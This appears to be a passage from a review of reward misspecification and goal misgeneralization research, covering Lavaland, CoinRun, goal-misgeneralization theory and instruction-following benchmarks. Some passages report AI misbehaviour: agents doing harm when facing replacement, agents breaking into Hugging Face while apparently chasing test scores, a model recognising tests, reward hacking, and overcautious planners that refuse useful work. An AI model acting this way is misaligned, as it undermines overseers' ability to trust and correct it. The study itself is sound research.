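Uncertainty about lava changes the route only if the planner takes it into account. Suppose that in the new terrain the target is worth 20 points and each step still subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps, one on lava, while a dirt route takes eight. The three candidate lava weights are equally likely.

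| Lava weight | Value of the short route | Value of the dirt route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +10 | 26 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | 6 | 12 |

A planner that maximises the worst-case reward takes the dirt route, but one that maximises the average reward crosses the lava, just like a robot that takes a written zero literally. Maximising the average over several reward functions is always equivalent to planning with a single reward function that is their average, so computing the uncertainty has no effect on the plan.

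Rewards are meaningful only relative to each other, which causes a problem for worst-case planning. Adding the same constant to a feature everywhere leaves an average-case planner's choice unchanged, but it can change a worst-case planner's choice. If the encoding gives one action zeros for all its features, that action scores zero under every candidate reward, and the robot will pick it unless some alternative is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured rewards against a reference point. Of the three they tried, the best was the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on behaving much as it did then. This is a sensible default for crossing a field with a few patches of lava, but a poor one if the new job should look nothing like the old one.

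### The experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared it with the share for a robot that maximised the written reward literally.

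In the first of four set-ups, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In the second, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but on the test map one sensor registered some cells as grass while the other registered them as the target. A written reward that relies on the wrong sensor leads the robot to these cells. Inverse reward design treats a reward based on the other sensor as just as probable, so the cautious robot heads for a target on which both sensors agree. The method reliably avoided the lava in the first set-up and the cells where the sensors disagreed in the second.

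The other two set-ups had no lava indicator. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice's intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of known terrain to predict these scores from the raw numbers. The results were about as good as in the simple set-ups, even without a lava indicator. In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. All the methods did much worse here. The literal robot did worse because there was a fair chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear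 function of the raw numbers, and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

No human designer took part. In the first two set-ups the researchers drew the written rewards at random. They also used those set-ups to choose among versions of the cautious planner, which may make the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh problems. Calculating *Z* means solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, which takes so much computation that the researchers had to approximate it. One approximation treats the written reward as if it were a set of demonstrations in the training terrain, and the better Alice is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it counts as. This works because, under the method's assumption, her formula is evidence of little more than which behaviour is good on grass and dirt.

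### Telling lava from grass

The robot can be uncertain about lava only if its features distinguish lava from what it has already encountered. Suppose a camera gives lava readings exactly halfway between those of dirt and grass. With a linear reward, every candidate must then place lava exactly halfway between them in value. If the robot has learned the values of dirt and grass, it will be just as confident about lava, and the worst case will not look bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the features were plain colour values, probably none of the candidate linear rewards would come close to what Alice wants, and the method could not be expected to work.

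Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, showed that a system can get useful uncertainty from raw images without hand-made features. They trained networks to predict rewards on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1 point, and an eleventh action, a kind of request for help, always earned 0.25. When they tested the system on pictures of clothing, a policy that relied on a single network chose the help action less than 2 per cent of the time. Separately trained networks make similar predictions for familiar digits but often make different ones for a boot. A policy that planned for the worst case among 20 networks chose the help action on 89 per cent of clothing pictures, 68 per cent of pictures of letters and only about 2 per cent of familiar digits.

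The 89 per cent figure comes from planning for each picture separately. When the same method had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures, the figure fell to 29 per cent, so the amount of caution depends heavily on how the designer sets up the worst case. The system also had an action that had given the same small reward for every picture in training, but a robot halfway across a lava field may have no such action.

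### When the new thing is the task

Worst-case planning looks wise here because lava really is dangerous. By taking the long way round, the cautious robot would lose 4 points if the true weight in the table were 0, and 14 if it were +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

Avoiding unfamiliar terrain is a bigger problem when the job requires crossing it. Suppose a geologist asks for an instrument in the middle of the lava field, and every route there takes four steps, three of them on lava. If the instrument is worth 20 points, the worst case for going is 20 − 4 − 30 = −14. Staying put is worth 0, so the robot stays put. It would stay even with a heat-proof chassis that let it cross easily, because it has no evidence that the geologist is content for it to drive on lava. Novel tasks in general involve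 much that is unfamiliar, so a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar cannot do them.

Designers can make the system less cautious. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) warns that attending only to improbable disasters could produce a car that never merges onto a busy highway. It proposes maximising *λ* times the average value plus (1 − *λ*) times the value in the bad cases. If we count only the worst case as bad, the short route in the table scores 16*λ* + 6(1 − *λ*), which beats the dirt route once *λ* exceeds 0.6. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) makes a similar trade-off in continuous environments whose workings the system does not know in advance. But somebody still has to choose *λ*. A value high enough for the robot to fetch the geologist's instrument may also be high enough to send Alice's robot into the lava, since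 the robot has no more information about lava in one case than in the other.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) run into the same problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They start with a reference policy, meaning an existing way of behaving, and a written reward that correlates with the true one in the situations that policy visits. Their system plans for the worst true reward consistent with this correlation. Across five environments, it had better worst-case results than an earlier method that simply penalised straying from the reference policy. But the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. Their guarantee of a minimum improvement therefore covers only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits, and a novel task may require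 going outside them.

### Getting more out of the designer

If the problem is a lack of evidence about lava, the designer can provide more by writing or choosing more rewards, as in several later methods.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tests a method in which people write a separate reward for each training environment. The software treats each reward as evidence about a single underlying aim and multiplies the likelihoods. Unlike the Lavaland tests, the experiments involved real people, including 30 online participants who set weights for five grid maps. Across the grid task and a robot-arm task, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing one reward for all environments, and it reduced the shortfall from the best possible behaviour in new environments by 69.8 per cent. The advantage was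 greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

Even a reward that works perfectly in training leaves gaps. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-booking assistant. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks a 7-dollar nonstop flight over a 6-dollar flight with a stop. She also dislikes overnight flights, but the assistant never wrongly chose one, so she forgets to penalise them, and it later books one because it is cheap. Plain inverse reward design can't recover her view of overnight flights from the reward she wrote. The paper's remedy is to offer her a few reward functions that all lead to second-best flights and see which she picks. In simulations, as few as five of these small choices led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design.

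These choices can reveal Alice's view only of things that appear among her options. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) used software to search a large collection of simulated traffic scenes for those most likely to expose a flaw in the current reward. The designer then wrote a new reward for each scene. This method improved a simulated car's behaviour faster than ordinary revision did. He and Dragan acknowledge that the robot can still fail in unanticipated ways if the real world differs drastically from the collection. Somebody therefore has to think of including lava in the simulator, which takes much the same foresight as including it in the reward.

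*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) avoids this by collecting the environments a robot encounters in use. The designer answers questions about each batch, and the updated probabilities carry over to the next. A feature that first appears after deployment can therefore still be given a weight, and until then a cautious planner limits the damage. Liampas reports that the method adapts quickly to new features in a small simulated grid, but lists "blindness to success", the tendency to pass up good things out of caution, as a limitation.

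### Instructions as evidence

Most people now direct AI systems in words, and a developer can treat an instruction either as a fixed standard or as evidence of what the person wants. *RDA* (2026) treats it as a fixed standard. The designer gives an instruction, and the software searches for a reward function whose trained policy scores highest against it. Anything the instruction leaves out won't affect the score unless the scorer fills the gap.

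*Masked IRL* (2025) is closer to inverse reward design. A person tells a robot to "stay away", without saying from what, and demonstrates a movement. A language model, GPT-5, receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, GPT-5 can infer that the person meant the table. If the path avoids several objects, GPT-5 lists every reading that fits, and the robot's reward model trains on all of them. As with Alice's reward, the meaning of the words depends on the situation in which the person used them. But the demonstration must still contain the thing to avoid, so saying "stay away" beside a table gives the robot no information about lava.

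Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start with a task described in words and ask the designer for its basic objectives and a measurable outcome or outcomes for each. Their procedure keeps every set of weights consistent with her stated preferences, then narrows the range with further comparisons. If one objective is to keep the robot intact and the measured outcome is damage, the reward could cover lava even though she never thought of it, but the robot would still have to predict that lava causes damage. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shares only the caution and does not involve working out what the person wanted. Its method calibrates how strongly the selection of a language model's answers follows an imperfect reward, which limits the harm a bad reward can do.

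Language models could also supply the prior that Alice's robot lacked, one that already counts lava as dangerous. Inverse reward design leaves the probabilities for lava at their prior values, so such a prior would solve her problem without making the robot avoid gold. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models small text maps and a list of possible moves, with no description of the goal or the dangers. The models correctly identified tiles marked L as lava. In a test where the layout changes, GPT-5-mini steered around the lava in one run. In another it recognized the lava but misjudged its position relative to the gap and moved up while still underneath a lava tile. All four models averaged well below the maximum score of about 40 on this test, from −6.5 to −54.7.

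The models were less reliable with things that people rarely write about. One map contained a tile marked I, which could shut the agent down, and the test measured whether the agent would let this happen. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it must have picked the object up.

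## CoinRun: the right reward in training, the wrong goal afterwards

Alice's robot was at risk because her reward was wrong about lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues found that a system can also go wrong in new surroundings when its reward is right everywhere. Their best-known example uses a video game called CoinRun.

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle or collects the coin, and only the coin gives a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure whether an agent can play levels it has never seen. Software generates the levels, so an agent can train on far more of them than it could memorise.

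Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries moves and an algorithm makes the moves that led to reward more likely. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which matched the intended task exactly. But in every training level, the coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on levels where the coin could be anywhere the character could reach.

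The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agents' experience favoured neither goal, just as the clerk's piles favoured neither date nor invoice number.

An agent that runs right will touch some coins by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a script that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. Training on coins had therefore gained the agent less than four percentage points over the script, and Armstrong and colleagues think even this may be because the agent died less often on the way.

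Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and higher percentages reduced it further. The original 100,000 levels varied widely in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the end, so training did not distinguish between getting the coin and reaching the end.

A little variation in where the reward appears during training isn't always enough to teach the right goal. In a second game, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then retrained it with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner, but the mouse kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

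### Which wrong goal the agent learned

The agent may have learned to go right, but going to the end wall would explain the same runs. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and each time passed through and kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, which is slightly inaccurate because the agent ran past that location when it could.

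The system has a second network, the critic, which estimates the reward still to come and guides the training of the network that picks the moves. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had thus produced a different wrong goal in each network. A developer who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

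In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it even tried to reach the picture of its own keys in the corner of the screen. The agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal is easier to learn when the agent achieves it more often than the intended one, or when it depends on simpler features.

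### Competence in the service of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term for any learning system. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but behaves as some other goal would require instead of the intended one. A system counts as capable of a task if developers could quickly get it to do the task well, for instance with a better prompt or a little more training. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so the system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

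Three failures can look alike from outside:

| Failure | The reward | Behaviour in the new situation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward | Favours the wrong behaviour | Competent, with a high score | Rewarded for distance, the agent runs past the coin |
| Incompetence | Correct | Aimless, with a low score | The agent jumps into the first obstacle |
| Goal misgeneralization | Correct | Competent, with a low score | Rewarded for coins, the agent runs past the coin |

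An agent might run past the coin because the reward was wrong or because it learned the wrong goal from the right reward. Its behavior is the same in both cases, so an observer has to know what the reward was to tell which happened.

Incompetence is easier to recognise, and Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for it. The test estimates the probability that an agent was heading for a goal rather than reacting to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule. On a small grid, the test gave a path that led efficiently to the wrong square a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, and a path that wandered about 7 per cent. The researchers constructed these paths themselves to represent each failure, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

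The distinction matters because competence can make the outcome worse. One of the agents that Shah and colleagues studied had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and lost points at each wrong sphere, even though it could observe its past reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost almost no points.

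Their language-model example involves no reward. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample conversations about simple sums with letters in them. In each one, the model asked the user for the values of exactly two letters and then gave the answer. Gopher coped well with new sums that had one or three unknown letters. The prompt also instructed it to give the value once all variables were known, but when a user asked for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user had told it. Gopher could do the addition, but it had picked up the rule that it should ask at least one question first, which fitted the samples as well as the intended rule did.

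An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training contains evidence against it. In another of the examples, an agent collected apples for reward, lost points to monsters, and could pick up shields against them. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around. In games of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Only apples had earned reward in training, but a policy that overvalued shields scored well enough in short games for the error to persist. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

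The agent in that game also created the unfamiliar situation by winning. Something similar happened to an agent rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer remained. While the agent was clumsy, faster chopping was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually felled the whole forest, and it learned to leave some trees standing only after a long period of almost no reward.

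### What the impossibility theorem proves

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a lemma about goals in general that formalizes the CoinRun problem. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to honestly report what it believes, including about matters its developers cannot check.

The lemma concerns an intended goal *U* and some other goal *V*. A training environment is ambiguous between them if, in every situation available for training, the best policies for *U* are exactly the best policies for *V*. The two goals diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for *V* is very poor by the standard of *U*. Suppose both conditions hold and the training method may return any agent that performs perfectly by *U* in the training situations. Then the method may return an agent that pursues *V* in new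 situations.

An agent that pursues *V* everywhere performs perfectly by *U* in training, because the same policies are best for both there. The method may therefore return such an agent.

The example for honesty is an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two reports differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where people would most like to rely on the agent. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, the feedback itself is faulty, and every agent that is optimal for it reproduces the engineer's verdicts.

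The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that the training method is indifferent between agents that perform equally well. Real methods favour some of these agents over others, as the CoinRun agents' tendency to go right illustrates, and the lemma would not apply to a method that favoured the intended goal. The paper's abstract states that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, but the theorem supports only the narrower claim in the paper's conclusion, which is limited to indifferent methods.

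Friedl and colleagues prove that the unintended outcome is possible but don't estimate how likely it is. They assume that agents remain perfectly capable however circumstances change, which no real system does, and that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Their lemma doesn't apply once training includes situations where the goals lead to different actions, such as the 2 per cent of levels with a moved coin.

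### How training settles an ambiguity

We therefore need experiments to find out how often systems learn the unintended goal, and results so far are mixed on how predictable the outcome is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed this up with over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. The agents had learned to detect the object through an arbitrary one of the image's colour channels. Repeating the training with different random choices could change an agent's preference.

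Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a more consistent pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, most of them on two such goals in succession. They then tested each agent on every possible pair from 24 objects, some with shapes or colours absent from training. Training had not determined which object the agent should prefer. Even so, a single score for each object, set separately for each agent, correctly predicted which of two objects the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for checking.

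Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' maze. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent learned to value the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change its final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model that accurately predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Similar predictions would be valuable to developers of language models, which are also trained in stages, but nobody has shown that rules found in small mazes carry over to these models.

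There is less controlled evidence on language-model agents, which carry out long jobs by using software. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that training on feedback may reward an agent for appearing correct rather than for finishing the job. Over a long job, a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone detects it. As a remedy, the survey considers scoring each step of the system's reasoning as well as its final answer. The evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where someone can check a step on its own, and does not show that scoring steps would catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal throughout. The survey also finds that experiments have not established whether training on written principles works over long tasks.

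Li and colleagues' email agents, many of which did harm when facing replacement, come closer to a controlled test. Incidents in real use are harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They were competently pursuing something nobody had asked for. But if their training had rewarded high scores however the agents obtained them, the reward was at fault. The incident would be goal misgeneralization only if training had rewarded the right things and the agents had still learned to pursue scores.

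### Training levels that expose the difference

Moving the coin in some levels works if the designer has noticed that "go right" is a rival goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues look for a method that doesn't require anyone to notice the rival goal.

A mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese in a maze, but it always goes to the top left corner, where the cheese usually is. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of training levels and the mouse misses it every time, its average score is 0.99. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so a run that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may well end with this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average.

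Their alternative is to judge a policy by its worst level. In each level, they measure its regret:

regret = best score attainable in the level − score the policy gets

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in the usual levels and 1 in any solvable level where it misses the cheese. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and adds them to the training set, so the mouse trains on more and more levels where the cheese is not in the corner. In the ideal case, training produces a policy whose regret stays within the tolerated shortfall in every level, so it must go to the cheese.

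The adversary helps but doesn't always work. The researchers tested three small grid games. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10 per cent of the total in two games and about 1 per cent in the third. In the corner game, every version of the adversary worked when 1 per cent of levels were revealing. The strongest version also edited levels to make new ones and calculated regret exactly by solving each level. It worked in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

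Exact regret is rarely available, though. When the same adversary had to estimate the best attainable score from the best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. Agents almost never did well by luck in the revealing levels, so the adversary underestimated how far their scores fell below the best attainable.

The method also needs a simulator that can produce revealing levels and a reward that is correct in them. CoinRun meets both conditions, because designers can put the coin anywhere and it is always worth 10 points. Alice's reward doesn't meet the second, because her score for lava was arbitrary and an adversary that sent her robot into lava would have trained it on that score. For a novel task, there may be nobody who knows which situations would be revealing or how the system should behave in them.

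### Wider training for language models

In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), Herd argues for more varied training and against sorting cases simply into those inside and outside the training distribution, since some new cases differ more from the training examples than others. Suppose a network learns to recognise forks from examples with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is new but falls between familiar cases, while a six-tined fork falls outside their range in one respect. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is new in several respects at once, and the network is far more likely to get it wrong.

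Herd fears that developers will train a model on small everyday jobs and trust that what it learns will carry over to momentous decisions. The proposal is to include those decisions in training. For example, a user might give convincing reasons why the model should copy itself out of its developer's control, or someone might argue that its real goal is not the one it was given. Software would generate many versions of each decision, varying the setting, length and irrelevant details. These could make up a small part of the training, so the added cost might be modest.

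According to the essay, this could backfire. A system that reasons well might conclude that it had been mistaken about its goals if a developer trained it to seek power and then, at the end, to describe itself as a harmless assistant.

A reader raised the more immediate problem that Anthropic had apparently trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 in much this way, and the model had become better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in a real emergency. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired and called this bad news for alignment in general, but suggested that the examples may have been too few and too similar.

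Another reader asked which of the vast number of dimensions of a text a developer should vary. Herd replied that nobody knows. A model trained to be honest might learn to be honest only when someone can detect a lie, and any examples in which someone could detect one would fit both lessons. A third objection is that a process able to generate the right action for every new situation could make the decisions itself. Herd thinks building that process's judgements into the model would be cheaper to run, but this does not explain where the right judgements come from.

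### Extending a concept

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct a CoinRun agent after training, using unlabelled experience of new levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), belongs to their company, Aligned AI. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and recorded what it saw, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these recordings with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

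A cautious version of the agent then maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. In another version, a person chose between the candidates after looking at one picture representing each, and the agent trained further on the chosen reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% |
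| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, based on how far each agent outperformed the script. The agent got the coin in about 13 more levels per hundred than the ordinary agent did, but still missed it in more than a quarter of them. It could also explore and train in the changed levels, unlike the ordinary agent. Nobody outside the company can examine the method in full, and the paper tests it on one game.

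Because ACE had first found the two readings, a person could settle with one answer what 100,000 levels had left ambiguous. Averaging worked reasonably well because an agent can satisfy both goals by collecting the coin and then running to the end. The assistant closing a dead man's email account can't compromise this way if one reading of the request keeps the chess newsletter and the other cancels it.

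A harder case is one where people have no settled view. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive trained to raise a company's share price. The AI has the company make half-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and give them to shareholders. The government bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders now own rare and helpful companions, as the AI had planned. Most people would want to know more before judging this. Armstrong thinks they could reach a sensible verdict, though it might depend on which analogy occurred to them first, such as keeping pets or employing servants. He argues that a very capable system would face such cases constantly and would have to extend human values to them much as people do.

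By August 2026, Armstrong had turned this into a research programme. In his approach, a system should first notice that a situation does not fit its training, then find the concepts that matter in it, and then weigh them. He thinks language models weigh concepts well but are poor at the first two steps. In an informal test, he described a plucked chicken to Claude as a small, pale, rather stupid fellow and asked whether it was human. Claude concluded that it was, without questioning the description.

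Critics doubt that this reveals a missing ability, because a person looking at the chicken would have far more information than a few words convey, and a model that could see it might do equally well. Armstrong answers that systems that describe scenes also fail in unfamiliar conditions, and that self-driving cars still need human oversight for this reason. Another critic accepts that language models generalize less well than people but thinks the gap is smaller than many assume. Armstrong concedes that each side can read the evidence as confirming its own view.

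The critics also ask how anyone would verify that a system had extended human values correctly. Armstrong answers that researchers with a good theory of generalization could test, and partly prove, that the system does this at least as well as a person would. But in a case like the teddy bears, people have not yet reached a judgement that a test could use.

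## Written instructions unlike those in training: from SCAN to IFBench

Nobody could tell the CoinRun agent to get the coin, because its only input was the picture on the screen. If a system accepts written instructions, a user can tell it what to do. But the system learned what instructions mean from the ones in its training, and users write different ones.

Lake and Baroni introduced an early test of this, called SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). SCAN is a miniature language with more than 20,000 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, then a standard tool for sequences of words. One network read the command a word at a time and condensed it into a list of numbers, and another turned those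 numbers into actions. Training took 100,000 trials, each with one command and its actions.

The results depended on which commands the researchers held back. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) describes the easy version, in which the model trains on a random 80 per cent of the commands. In the hard version, the word "jump" occurs in training only on its own, while other verbs also occur in combinations such as "walk twice" and "run thrice". The test consists of all the longer commands that contain "jump".

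*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review, reports that recurrent networks got 100 per cent of the easy test right and 12.5 per cent of the hard one. It explains that a command in the easy test, such as "look around left twice and jump right twice", is new as a whole, but both of its halves occur in training. "Jump twice", from the hard test, can't be divided into commands that occur in training. Someone who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean would still get it right at once. But in training "jump" had always called for exactly one jump, so the examples also fitted the rule that it always does.

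Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, later did better than recurrent ones on the hard tests. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their remaining errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. Researchers also made other hard versions. In one, described in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021), "around" and "right" both appear in training but never together.

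The SCAN networks were trained only on SCAN, so they had no other evidence that verbs can be swapped for one another. The result is therefore a poor guide to models trained on a large share of the world's text.

### Learning to follow instructions in general

A language model that has had only its original training can often pick up a task from examples but follows plain instructions poorly. Instruction tuning trains it further on many pairs of an instruction and a good response, covering tasks such as translation, arithmetic and answering questions. Kumar (2026) recounts in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* that models tuned this way did well on tasks left out of the tuning. They sometimes matched or beat larger untuned models, or models given examples.

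This is the main evidence against a blanket claim that AI systems fail at any task missing from their training. Its weakness is that a model may have met the tasks in its original training, even though they were left out of the tuning. For example, it could have learned grammar correction from a web forum where people correct each other's grammar, even if nobody there calls it a task.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, examined how much such models rely on the instruction. They tuned T5, a Google language model, on 1,462 language tasks, each with a written definition, and tested it on 154 others. They then damaged the definitions of the new tasks. The table below shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on three kinds of English task. Each cell gives the score with the definition alone, then the score with the definition plus two worked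 examples.

| Definition of the new task | Is the question answerable? | Word analogies | Does one sentence follow from another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8 / 63.6 | 19.7 / 51.8 | 40.1 / 46.6 |
| Common small words deleted | 44.2 / 63.2 | 7.6 / 50.5 | 31.6 / 44.5 |
| Words in random order | 20.1 / 59.4 | 14.2 / 50.5 | 8.6 / 41.5 |
| Definition of some other task | 2.4 / 53.3 | 1.8 / 38.2 | 1.2 / 28.3 |

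With another task's definition and no examples, the model got almost nothing right, so it was not ignoring the definition. Adding two examples recovered most of the lost score. Gu and colleagues report that a random definition with examples mostly beat the correct definition alone, though not on the sentence task in the last column. They concluded that nobody had yet found an effective way to teach a model a task by instruction alone. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

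### Twenty-five kinds of constraint and 58 new ones

Many instructions include limits on the answer, such as "use at most ten sentences". IFEval, a popular test of whether language models keep to such limits, uses 25 types that a short program can check. By 2025, even models with two billion parameters, tiny by current standards, could score above 80 per cent on it.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types. This suspicion had some support, since at least one developer's technical report describes generating training data from IFEval's list of constraints. The researchers therefore wrote a new test, IFBench, with 58 other types of constraint and 300 prompts. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires every *n*th word to be in French.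 GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50 per cent.

Lack of skill probably explains some of this gap. A model may interpret "every fifth word in French" correctly and then lose count. A low score on IFBench therefore does not show whether the model misunderstood the instruction or understood it but could not carry it out.

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 constraint types for training, separate from the 58 in the test. They used reinforcement learning to train several small models on these and IFEval's 25, rewarding answers that passed the checking program.

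| Model | IFEval before / after | IFBench before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 81.1 / 92.2 | 25.5 / 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 / 89.1 | 31.3 / 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 / 74.5 | 16.7 / 44.6 |

All three models improved on constraint types they had never trained on, though they still failed more than half of the new test. Training on a larger and more varied set of types helped with new ones, as did putting several constraints in one prompt. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results, even though IFBench prompts contain at most two.

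Even changing the numbers in an instruction could lower a model's performance. The researchers trained one model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, with other constraints changed in the same way. It consistently did worse than models trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range did about as well as those models, and often better.

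### Obeying the constraint and forgetting the job

The checking programs test only the constraint, so a model can pass while neglecting the rest of the request. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a word problem about a flower shop. The user asked how far to cut the price per pot to maximise profit, and also asked for certain words and a minimum length. The trained model's answer mostly repeated the required words. When GPT-4.1 judged how well answers handled the request apart from the constraint, it rated the models lower after this training than before.

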